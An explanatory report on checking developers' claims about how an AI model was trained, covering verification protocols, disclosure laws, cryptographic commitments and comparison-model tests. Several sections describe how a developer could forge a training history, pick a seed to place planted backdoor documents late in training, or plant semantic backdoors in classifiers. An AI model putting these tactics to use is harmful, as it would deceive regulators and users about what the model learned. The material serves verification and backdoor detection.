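# How to verify which data and algorithm an AI system was trained with

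## What there is to verify about a training run

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that a program adjusts gradually as it processes a large body of text. The developer, the organisation that runs this training, often makes claims about it afterwards, such as that it used only licensed books or stayed under a legal threshold for computing power. Verifying a training run means checking such claims from outside. The verifier may be a regulator, an auditor, a customer or another state.

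A model's weights are tables of numbers with no readable record of their origin, and two models that behave alike may come from quite different data. The developer holds the logs and the dataset, so it is usually the only party with direct evidence of how the run was done, and it has commercial reasons not to disclose it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a curve of how well Anthropic's models predict text and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data.

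In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen report in *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable* that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's model Fable, which means training it on Fable's outputs. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation unfounded. Moonshot's head of business had already credited K3's performance to the company's own optimizer and network design, according to 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*. Outsiders had not witnessed the training, so they could check neither Kratsios's claim about the data nor Moonshot's claim about the algorithm.

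Outsiders could still examine K3's behaviour. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and that a researcher's statistical analysis found it did so in a notable share of answers. This is only a hint, since a model can also pick up the name from chatbot transcripts on the open web. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the charge. By October, newer Moonshot and DeepSeek models faced the same kind of allegation, this time of copying OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026).

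*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes assessment from verification. Finding out what went into K3 with no declaration to start from would be assessment. Verification is the narrower task of confirming or refuting a claim that the developer trained a given model on a given dataset. The paper also warns against auditing datasets alone, because a dataset free of harmful or copyrighted material proves nothing about the model if the developer trained on a different dataset.

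### One training step and the claim

At each training step, the program takes a batch, a small slice of the data cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position in the batch, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss at a single position is about 1.39 if p is one quarter and zero if p is one.

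The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An optimizer uses the gradient to adjust every weight slightly so that the loss falls. The simplest optimizer sets the new weights to W − ηg, where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the change. Adam, a common optimizer, also keeps two running averages for each weight, called the optimizer's state, and uses them to compute the change. One is an average of the weight's past gradients and the other is an average of their squares.

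Written as a function, with W for the weights, S for the optimizer's state and B for the batch, step number t is

(Wₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁) = f(Wₜ, Sₜ, Bₜ).

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) builds a verification protocol on this form. The form is useful to a verifier because each step depends on the past only through W and S. Anyone who has a checkpoint, a saved copy of both, can therefore repeat one part of a run without repeating the rest.

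A whole run is f applied over and over, which shortens the developer's claim to

W = A(D, r).

W now stands for the finished weights and D for the declared data. A is the declared algorithm, which consists of the code, the network's design, the optimizer and all the settings. The seed r starts the random number generator, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data. The training record is the fuller evidence for the claim and contains the ordered batches, code, settings, seed and checkpoints.

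Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that hardware noise keeps any two training runs from producing exactly the same weights, so their checks accept a small distance between the weights. Liu and Sharma (2026) instead design for exact repetition of single training steps.

The formula suits pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict a fixed body of text. It is less suited to reinforcement learning, which usually follows, because much of the data is created during the run, as the model produces answers and the program rewards the good ones. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not cover this case.

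### What counts as a valid proof

Choi and colleagues gave the problem its formal definition, under the name Proof-of-Training-Data. Suppose a developer trains on data D with settings M and obtains weights W. M holds everything else that someone would need to repeat the run, so it covers both A and r. During the run the developer also keeps some evidence J, in practice the series of checkpoints. A valid protocol tells the developer what to keep and the verifier what to test, and it meets two conditions:

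- Completeness: the verifier accepts the true package (D, M, J, W) with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- Soundness: for every false package (D′, M′, J′) with D′ ≠ D that a cheat could feasibly compute for the same W, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. The probabilities are taken over the hardware's noise and the random choices of both the verifier and the cheat.

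The check must also take far less computation than the training, because a government that repeated the whole run for every model would need as much computing power as all its developers together. This limit weakens soundness, since a verifier who looks at only a sample will almost certainly miss a D′ that differs from D in a handful of documents. Choi and colleagues accept this and aim to catch lies about a substantial fraction of the data. They call their tests heuristics and do not claim to have met the definition.

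How small δ₂ must be depends on who might cheat. The definition assumes that the developer lies only if it expects to get away with it. A 50% chance of exposure may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it may not deter a state that needs to deceive its treaty partners only once.

Liu and Sharma define soundness by the number of steps in the record that do not follow from the declared f, and bound the chance that a record with at least k such steps passes. They separately bound the chance that a record passes if every step is correct but it does not contain the weights on offer. In their scheme, honest developers pass with probability 1. This version of soundness is more useful to a regulator than one based only on whether D′ ≠ D, because it links the effort of checking to the amount of cheating that the check can find.

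The soundness condition of Choi and colleagues also covers only false data, so it does not cover a developer that declares the right dataset but the wrong learning rate. Shavit had earlier defined a wider problem that includes the training settings but, according to Choi and colleagues, did not solve it. Verifying the algorithm is therefore a harder task than the one in the best-known definition.

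### Why the starting point cannot be free

A developer can make the claim W = A(D′, r) true for any weights W and any innocuous dataset D′ by declaring that the run began at W and setting the learning rate to zero. A verifier who repeats the run will confirm the claim.

A verifier would reject so crude a record, but a cheat can forge more convincing ones. The cheat can start close to W and use a short run to cover the remaining distance. Choi and colleagues report from earlier work that tests of whether initial weights look random are loose enough for such a starting point to pass. The cheat can also make up batches, or reorder real ones, so that each gradient points towards W.

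For this reason, Choi and colleagues split soundness into two requirements. Faithfulness means the verifier can detect checkpoints that the declared training could not have produced. Uniqueness means the developer cannot find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same weights. Cryptographic proofs of training need the same care. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers models made of decision trees, requires anyone who produces a valid proof to know a dataset from which the stated algorithm yields the model. If the stated algorithm allowed any starting point, the trivial history above would meet this requirement.

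The scheme of Choi and colleagues removes the developer's choice of initial weights and data order. A public random number generator produces both from a seed computed from the dataset, so changing one bit of one document changes the initial weights and the order of the data. The developer can still choose one 32-bit number, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. This leaves about 4.3 billion possible starting points per dataset.

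The argument that a cheat can't feasibly find a random start that leads to the weights W by searching relies on a symmetry. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so a layer with b units has b! equivalent arrangements. Training from a rearranged start ends at the same result rearranged, and all arrangements of a random start are equally likely, so there are an enormous number of possible end points. The argument fails for purely linear models, where every start leads to much the same solution. For deep networks, it assumes that the rearranged end points lie far apart, which Choi and colleagues do not prove.

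Many developers legitimately start from an existing model and train it further. The earlier weights are then an extra input to the claimed training run, and the claim can be no more credible than the evidence about where those weights came from.

### The false statements a check must catch

Each part of W = A(D, r) can be false, and so can the link between the record and the model.

1. The developer did not use some of the declared data. It may want to save computing power, or to take credit for safety training that it skipped.
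2. The developer used undeclared data. This covers pirated books, another company's model outputs, material on writing cyberattacks, and the few documents it takes to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for forbidden behaviour). It also covers plain underreporting of how long the run was.
3. The developer used another algorithm. The code or the settings differ from the declared ones, perhaps only for a while: Choi and colleagues mention a learning rate secretly lowered for a stretch, to shrink a suspicious jump in the weights.
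4. The developer chose the seed or the starting point to suit its purpose. Besides the tricks described above, it may have started from somebody else's trained model and presented the result as its own work from scratch.
5. The record comes from another model. It may describe a real and blameless run that produced different weights, or join the beginning of one run to the end of another.

A developer can also use one false claim to hide another. Training on undeclared data moves the weights further than expected between two checkpoints. If the developer also leaves out an equal amount of declared data, the number of examples matches the declaration again and the excess movement shrinks. Reuel and colleagues consider it a weakness of the 2023 protocol that it was tested only against individual attacks, not combinations of them.

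### Who asks, and what they can see

| Who asks | Typical question | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator, or an auditor working for it | Did the run stay within the rules on data and computing power? | Potentially everything, under confidentiality |
| Treaty partner or rival laboratory | Did the other side keep to an agreed limit? | Neither data nor weights, unless the agreement provides for it |
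| Customer of a training service | Did the service run my algorithm on my data, in full? | Data, algorithm and finished weights, but no view of the machines |
| Rights holder | Is my work in the training data? | The public interface, sometimes the weights |

How precise a check must be depends on the question being asked. A regulator with a threshold for computing power needs to know whether the real run was, say, twice as long as the declared one. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic once called 10²⁶ operations a starting point for regulation but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. It also reports an Anthropic co-founder's remark that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power behind the company's models, which suggests that such a threshold works poorly when it is applied to guesses. A rights holder, by contrast, may care about a single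 book among millions of documents, and Choi and colleagues concede that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations.

Treaty partners and rivals have the least access to a developer's training runs and perhaps the most reason to doubt its claims about them. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes that laboratories commit not to cross common limits on development until they can better understand and monitor AI. Any such pact depends on figures that each member reports about its own models.

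The methods also differ in what the verifier can access. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) distinguishes auditing, where the developer trusts the verifier with the training data but the verifier may not trust the developer, from certification, where neither trusts the other and the data stay hidden. Choi and colleagues work in the auditing setting, so their verifier receives the data, weights and code and must keep them safe. Liu and Sharma want a public certificate that discloses much less. If the training data are open, their verifier can check whether a given sample was in the run. If only the weights are open, the scheme still guards against undeclared data, provided the developer produced the certificate during training. A user who can only send questions to the model cannot make either check.

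### The example run

The resources needed for verification depend on the training run, so the calculations from here on all use the same imaginary pretraining run. In it, a developer trains a model with 8 billion weights (also called parameters) on 2 trillion tokens in 500,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 6 × 8 billion × 2 trillion | 9.6 × 10²² operations |
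| Tokens per step | 2 trillion ÷ 500,000 | 4 million |
| Checkpoint intervals | 500,000 ÷ 1,000 | 500 |
| Computing time | 9.6 × 10²² ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) | about 67,000 GPU-hours |
| Time per interval | 67,000 ÷ 500 | about 133 GPU-hours |
| One full checkpoint | 8 billion × 14 bytes | about 112 GB |
| All checkpoints | 500 × 112 GB | 56 TB |

The factor 6 is a standard approximation. For each token, every weight requires one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and about four more operations when the program computes the gradient. Computing only the loss therefore takes a third as many operations as a training step, a ratio that Choi and colleagues also use. The table is based on an assumed sustained rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each GPU, the kind of chip that does this arithmetic. A thousand GPUs would finish in just under three days.

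The 14 bytes per weight consist of a 2-byte working copy, a 4-byte precise copy and 4 bytes for each of Adam's two averages. Someone who kept only the working copies would need 16 GB per checkpoint but could not resume the run exactly, because the optimizer's state would be missing.

The checkpoints are spaced as in the main experiment of Choi and colleagues, who trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The example run takes about 15,000 times as much arithmetic as theirs but is still small by the standards of the leading laboratories. A run at the 10²⁶ threshold would take about a thousand times as much arithmetic as the example run, and any check whose computation grows in proportion to the training would grow by the same factor.

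## Getting a declaration precise enough to check

A verifier can test the claim W = A(D, r) only if the developer has stated the data D, the algorithm A and the seed r exactly. Two laws now in force, one in the European Union and one in California, require developers to publicly describe their training data. Both laws allow descriptions too vague to test, and neither requires developers to disclose the training algorithm or the seed.

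### The European summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding tools, to publish a summary of the content they trained on. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage of training. Providers of free, open models must complete it too. How much a provider must reveal depends on where the data came from.

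| Source of the data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
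| Web pages the provider collected | Names of the collecting programs, the period, and the top 10% of domain names by volume (fewer for small firms) |
| Users' data | Whether the provider used any, and from which services |
| Outputs of other AI models | Names of the models if they are on the market, otherwise some information about them |

The provider reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The example run used 2 trillion tokens, so it belongs in the middle box, as would a run on four times as much text. Providers don't have to give the proportions in which they mixed their sources. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, may check whether a provider filled in the form correctly, but the notice rules out checks on whether particular works were in the training data.

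The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that in January 2026 they found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and added a Microsoft document about its Phi-4 model, which resembled the form but did not carry its title. They scored all five on transparency (how clear and complete the information was) and usefulness (how easily a reader could find and understand it), using up to 242 questions.

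| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

These scores measure how well a developer filled in the form. Bria AI declared that it trained only on licensed data. The form requires little information about such data, and the scoring skips questions that do not apply, so a developer can earn a high score with a short declaration like Bria's whether or not it is true. Rights holders whose work Bria did not license would most like to know whether its declaration is true, but they can't learn that from the score.

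On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). One set went to companies that had neither published a summary nor joined informal talks with the Office (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). If their answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a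 model itself and, in serious cases, restrict its availability in the EU.

Many more summaries now exist. By the start of December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker run from Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that lacked a required one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all published some, and every one that the Lab has graded received a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. None of the 80 is for Kimi K3. The form is directly relevant to the accusation against Moonshot because it requires a provider that trained on the outputs of another company's model to name that model.

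The summaries also leave out details that the form requires. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated versions they had used. No provider listed the websites it had crawled itself. Some wrote that they "may use" a certain filter, which leaves open whether they did.

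### California's twelve items and the xAI suit

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022 to post a "high-level summary" of the training datasets, covering twelve items listed by Mondaq. Developers must give the datasets' sources or owners, purpose, size (which may be a range) and types of data. They must also state whether the datasets were bought or licensed, and whether they include personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material under copyright, trademark or patent. The remaining items are any cleaning of the data, the collection period, the date of first use, and any use of synthetic data (data generated by an AI model).

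OpenAI and Anthropic both posted answers that list categories, such as publicly available information, data from partners, data from users and synthetic data, but name no specific dataset. The statute does not define how much detail a high-level summary needs, so it is hard to say that these answers fall short.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) summarizes both sides in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* xAI argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes its property by making it reveal trade secrets. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, like other disclosures sellers must make, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish.

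A district judge refused on 4 March to suspend the law for xAI while the case proceeds, and xAI appealed. The appeal judges seemed sceptical of the company's case at the hearing on 18 November, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026), though Popular AI notes that one also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force. Whitmer and Rashkovich, who filed a brief against xAI, warn in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026) that a victory for the company would give others a way to attack every state law on AI transparency.

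### Why nobody can test a summary against the weights

To test a claim about training, a verifier has to calculate something from the claim and compare the result with the weights or checkpoints. Suppose the developer of the example run declares that it used between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, licensed books and synthetic data. A vast number of datasets fit that description, and each would lead to different weights, as would each data order and seed. The verifier can't reconstruct a single batch from the description, so it can't repeat any of the training steps.

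Suppose the developer also trained on 20 billion tokens of pirated books, 1% of the total, and left them out of its summary. The verifier could not detect the omission by calculating anything from the summary. If the model reproduced one of the books word for word, that would be evidence that the book was in the data. But it might not contradict the summary, because pirated books circulate on the open web and the developer could say that "publicly available information" covered them.

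A longer description would not solve this. Even a complete list of web addresses doesn't establish exactly what data was used for training, because pages change from month to month and developers filter, trim and deduplicate what they collect.

### What a testable declaration contains

A testable declaration specifies every part of the training record exactly. The table lists these parts and adds how the data was prepared, because a model trains on processed tokens, while the legal questions are usually about the original documents. A fingerprint, explained below, is a short code that identifies one exact file.

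| Part | What the developer declares | What it allows the verifier to do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A fingerprint for every example, and the order of use | Rebuild any batch and confirm it is the declared one |
| Preprocessing code | The programs that filter, deduplicate and cut text into tokens | Trace a batch back to its original documents |
| Training code | Network design, loss, optimizer, software versions, type of chip | Repeat a training step |
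| Settings | Batch size, learning rate at every step, number of steps | Notice a learning rate that the developer lowered for a stretch |
| Seed | The number r and the generator that uses it | Recompute the initial weights and the data order |
| Starting weights | A fingerprint, and the earlier model's own declaration if there is one | Reject a run that began next to its own result |
| Checkpoints | A fingerprint of each, published when the developer saves it | Hold the developer to one history of the run |

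The declaration needs more entries for later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, a model is trained in environments, which consist of tasks, tools and often a program that grades the result. For tasks that a program can't grade, developers use a reward model, a separate AI model that scores answers. Changing the environments or the reward model changes the gradients, so the declaration has to specify both exactly. If the developer trained on another model's outputs, it should record that model's exact version, the prompts and the outputs. The outputs matter most, because nobody can regenerate them once the model's provider has retired it.

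A developer can't declare in advance the answers its model will produce during reinforcement learning. At most, it can fix the prompts, environments and reward model beforehand and fingerprint the answers as they appear. This gives weaker protection than a fixed dataset, because the developer can still influence the data while it knows the current weights.

Choi and colleagues cover an intermediate case, in which whole datasets arrive one after another during the run. The developer then computes a new seed for each dataset, which must have too many possible orders for the developer to search through. Ten documents, for example, have only about 3.6 million orders, which a computer can go through quickly.

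### Hashes and Merkle trees

The fingerprints come from a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure H that turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always returns 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but even the smallest change gives an unrelated one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. No one knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

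A developer that publishes the hash of a file has committed to that file. The developer can keep the file secret for years, and when it does show a file, anyone can check whether it is the same one by comparing its hash with the published hash.

A hash on its own does not hide a file that others can guess. A rival could hash every page in Common Crawl and look for matches in the developer's published list of hashes. The developer prevents this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each document before hashing it. It reveals each salt only when it reveals that document.

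The example run would have about 2 billion documents if each held 1,000 tokens, and their hashes would fill 64 GB. A Merkle tree condenses such a list into a single hash. With four documents d₁ to d₄, salts included, and ∘ for joining two strings end to end, the developer proceeds as follows:

1. Hash each document: h₁ = H(d₁), h₂ = H(d₂), h₃ = H(d₃), h₄ = H(d₄).
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash again: h₁₂ = H(h₁ ∘ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ∘ h₄).
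3. Join these two and hash once more: R = H(h₁₂ ∘ h₃₄).

The developer publishes only R, the root of the tree. If it later has to show that d₃ belongs to the set, it gives the verifier d₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier computes h₃ from the document, then h₃₄ from h₃ and h₄, then the root from h₁₂ and h₃₄, and compares the result with R. To pass off another document as d₃, the developer would have to produce the same R, which would mean finding two different inputs with the same hash. The verifier learns nothing about the other three documents except two hashes that look random.

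The proof also establishes the document's position, because the verifier has to know at each level whether to join a hash on the left or on the right. The verifier can therefore ask for, say, document number 1,234,567,890, and the developer can't substitute a different one. Doubling the number of documents adds one hash to the proof. For the 2 billion documents of the example run, a proof takes 31 hashes, or about 1 kilobyte.

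Hashing takes little compute compared with training. At 4 bytes per token, the example run's data would occupy 8 TB. One processor core working at an assumed 500 megabytes a second would hash the data in about four and a half hours and a 112 GB checkpoint in under four minutes.

Rights holders usually want to know whether a work is in the data, and this tree only helps to show that it is. To show that a work is absent, a developer could build a second tree with the hashes sorted by value and show that the work's hash would fall between two neighbouring entries. This would require hashes without secret salts, and it would only detect exact copies, because one extra space in the text produces a different hash.

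### Committing before training

If the developer commits only after training, it already knows the final weights W and can fit the record to them. It can leave out embarrassing documents or forge a training history that ends at W. Choi and colleagues point out that a cheat can make up batches that steer training towards W only if it knows the current weights when it chooses the data. A developer that must commit to its data before the first training step does not yet know those weights.

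The seed is harder to settle. In the scheme of Choi and colleagues it depends on the data:

r = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s)

Here a is the number of documents and s is a 32-bit number the developer chooses freely, so a cheating developer could use it to get a convenient data order. Suppose the developer has planted three documents that together create a backdoor, and wants them all in the last 1% of the run, where the model has the least time to forget them. A random order puts them there about once in a million tries. Roughly 4,300 of the 4.3 billion possible values of s would therefore work, and the developer can look for one before training starts. If the developer needs more tries, adding a space to any document gives another 4.3 billion orders to search.

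The remedy is a seed that neither side chose alone. Let C be a single hash of the data's root R, the code, the settings and any earlier model the run starts from.

1. The developer picks a long random number u, keeps it secret, and publishes C and H(u).
2. The verifier picks a random number v and publishes it.
3. The developer reveals u. The verifier checks it against H(u), and both sides compute r = H(C ∘ u ∘ v).
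4. A public generator turns r into the initial weights and the data order, and training starts.

Neither the developer nor the verifier could pick r to influence the run, because the developer had to fix C and u before it saw v, and the verifier chose v without knowing u. But a developer that dislikes r can still abandon the attempt and start over with a new u. Banning this would be impractical because honest developers also abandon runs, for instance when hardware fails. A public register of all attempts would at least let a verifier see if a company had made forty of them.

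A seed of this kind also shows that the recorded training must have happened after the verifier published v, because nobody could have known the initial weights before then. The example run takes almost three days on a thousand GPUs. If the developer declared a cluster of that size and presented the finished weights the morning after the verifier published v, the record would be false.

During the run, the developer publishes a hash of each checkpoint when saving it. The developer then can't alter the checkpoints to hide a suspicious jump in the weights after a verifier asks about it. All 500 hashes total 16 kilobytes.

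### Commitments to false statements

A commitment fixes what the developer declared but doesn't show that the declaration is true. A developer can commit to an unobjectionable dataset, draw a fair seed, and then train the model it sells on other data. The hashes will still match, because they are checked against the dataset it committed to. A developer could also commit to twenty datasets and later present whichever one is most convenient, unless a register ties each commitment to one named run.

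To check whether the declaration is true, a verifier has to compare the committed files with the weights. It can rerun parts of the training or use memorisation tests, which look for the traces that recent examples leave in a checkpoint. These comparisons are worth doing because the commitment prevents the developer from changing its account after learning which parts the verifier will examine.

### Trade secrets

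Developers object that such a declaration would reveal commercial secrets. xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. According to Mondaq's article on AB 2013, many companies regard the choice, mixture and cleaning of data as the secret recipe of their models. The Commission left the exact mixture out of its form for this reason. The objection has some force, because a public list of every document in order, together with the code and settings, would let a well-funded competitor repeat the training run.

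The developer can answer the verifier without publishing any of that. It commits now, using a few dozen bytes that reveal nothing about the data, and shows samples later under conditions that both sides have agreed on. Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier might receive only hashes at first, and that the developer would supply the matching data and weights only during the check, on a secure computing cluster. The two sides would have to agree on how many documents the verifier may open, who may read them, and what notes may leave the cluster. The verifier should pick the documents at random, after the developer has committed.

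Suppose the verifier in the example run opens 1,000 of the 2 billion documents. If 1% of the committed documents break the rules, the chance of seeing none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. At 0.1%, the chance rises to 37%, and the verifier would almost certainly miss a single forbidden book. Sampling also finds only what the developer put into the commitment, so it is better at catching carelessness or an overly favorable public summary than at catching a developer that left the bad data out.

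The sample also reveals the dataset's mixture of sources, which is one of the things developers most want to hide. From 1,000 random documents, a verifier can estimate each source's share to within about three percentage points. Confidentiality rules can limit who learns the mixture. Zero-knowledge proofs over the committed data could in principle confirm a fact about the dataset, such as an upper limit on one source's share, without anyone opening a document.

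The developer also has to keep the data for as long as a verifier may want to see it. If the developer deletes a document because a court or the author demands it, the document's hash stays in the tree, but nobody can check what the document contained.

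## Training comparison models on the same data or with the same algorithm

### Repeating the whole run

Once a developer has committed to its data D, algorithm A and seed r, the most direct check is to run A on D again and see whether the result is W. A comparison run is a training run done only for such a check. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), a list of research proposals on AI and public knowledge, notes that anyone able to develop AI could verify some of a laboratory's claims by repeating its main experiments or even entire training runs. It proposes working out what government auditors, opposition parties and allied states would need to do this.

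Repeating the example run takes another 67,000 GPU-hours, or about $130,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. A regulator could afford that occasionally. A run at the 10²⁶ threshold would take about 69 million GPU-hours and cost nearly $140 million. It would take almost eight years on a thousand GPUs.

Even repeating a training run with the same data and algorithm would probably not give exactly the same weights, because chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order each time. If the developer did not record the random seed, the two runs will differ even more.

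*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* removes the rounding differences by having the trainer share a log of its rounding with the auditor. The auditor retrains the model only if it decides to challenge the trainer. Both sides store hashes of their weights in a Merkle tree, and if the final hashes differ, they search for the step where the runs diverged. They first compare the hashes from halfway through the run. If those match, the runs diverged in the second half, otherwise in the first, and they repeat the comparison within that half. With a hash for every step, 19 comparisons would narrow the example run's 500,000 steps down to one. Anyone could then settle the dispute by repeating that step, which takes about eight minutes on one GPU.

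All of this requires the verifier to have both the data and the algorithm. A verifier that gets only the data can train a model on them with its own algorithm (the declared-data test below). If the developer will not hand over the algorithm or the data, it can run its secret algorithm on public data under supervision (the public-data test). In both tests, there is no reason to expect the models' weights to match, so the verifier has to compare the models' behavior.

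### A known algorithm on the declared data

In the declared-data test, the verifier trains a model on D using a reference algorithm (one it knows and trusts) and compares it with the developer's model. If the developer's model is much better, the developer may have a better algorithm, or it may have used more data or computing power than it declared. The verifier cannot tell which explanation is right from an overall score.

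Scores for separate subjects are more informative, because a more efficient algorithm would probably lower the loss on most kinds of text, while 20 billion tokens of pirated books would lower it mainly on books. If the developer's model can recite a chapter of a novel that is missing from D, that is much stronger evidence of extra training data, because no algorithm can work out the wording of a novel from other texts. Better chemistry scores are weaker evidence, since a good algorithm may learn more from the same textbooks.

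To tell whether a difference between two models is suspicious, the verifier also has to know how much models trained as declared differ from each other. The only way to find out is to train several.

### The mystery-shopping experiment

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) uses comparison models to check models that classify pictures. In its scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer of a company that trains models for others. The authority supplies the data and knows the training recipe, so it can train its comparison models with the declared algorithm. It receives a finished model from the company and has to decide whether the company secretly added data.

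The added data create what the study calls a semantic backdoor. The company takes pictures unrelated to the task and gives them all the same label. In one case, the task was to sort photographs into ten classes, including horses, and the added data taught the model to label fruit and vegetables as horses. An accuracy test on normal pictures would not detect the backdoor, because the poisoned models did as well on them as clean models. The poisoned models also gave the planted label to the backdoor pictures almost as reliably as they labelled normal ones.

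The authority proceeds as follows:

1. It trains 14 clean models on its own machines with the declared data and recipe. They differ only in their seeds, because an honest company's model could differ from them in the same way.
2. It trains 14 poisoned models. For each one it picks a class at random and adds unrelated pictures to it. It has to guess here, because it does not know what a dishonest company would add.
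3. It shows the same set of pictures to two models at a time and measures how differently they respond.
4. It gives each model a score, the median of its distances from the clean models.
5. It chooses the threshold that best separates its own clean models from its own poisoned ones, and flags the company's model if its score is higher.

To measure the distance, the study uses the raw scores that a model computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. If z₁ and z₂ are the two models' lists of raw scores for one picture, their distance on that picture is

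1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (|z₁| |z₂|).

This is zero when the lists are proportional and grows as they diverge. Berta and colleagues tried several ways to combine the values for all the pictures, and the standard deviation was the most reliable. That makes sense because a backdoor changes a model's response sharply on some pictures and hardly at all on others.

The best threshold has the highest J, which is the share of poisoned models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus one. The rates of missed backdoors and false alarms therefore add up to 1 − J, and guessing gives a J of about zero.

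The study tested each of the 28 models against a threshold set using the other 27. It used two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and two kinds of training. One was adversarial training, in which the program alters every picture slightly to raise the loss before the model learns from it. The table gives how many of the 28 models the test classified correctly, converted from the published values of J.

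| Pictures used for the comparison | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, ordinary training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal test pictures | 26 | 28 | 26 | 28 |
| Test pictures altered to mislead the model | 26 | 28 | 24 | 28 |
| Pictures generated from the model itself | 26 | 26 | 25 | 26 |
| Random noise | 25 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
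| K-Arm, an existing detector that uses no comparison models | 19 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

In three of the four cases, K-Arm was right about only 14 of the 28 models, which is no better than guessing, because it looks for small trigger patterns and these backdoors have none. Berta and colleagues conclude that the authority should require adversarial training when it buys a model. However, the perfect results rest on only 28 models, and the study's confidence interval for 28 correct answers out of 28 includes a true error rate of about 10%.

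The best choice of pictures also varied with the task. For a model that recognised a hundred people's faces, using generated pictures gave 15 correct results, barely better than guessing, while using the original training pictures gave 24. The authority can at least discover this beforehand on its own models and choose a task on which the test works well.

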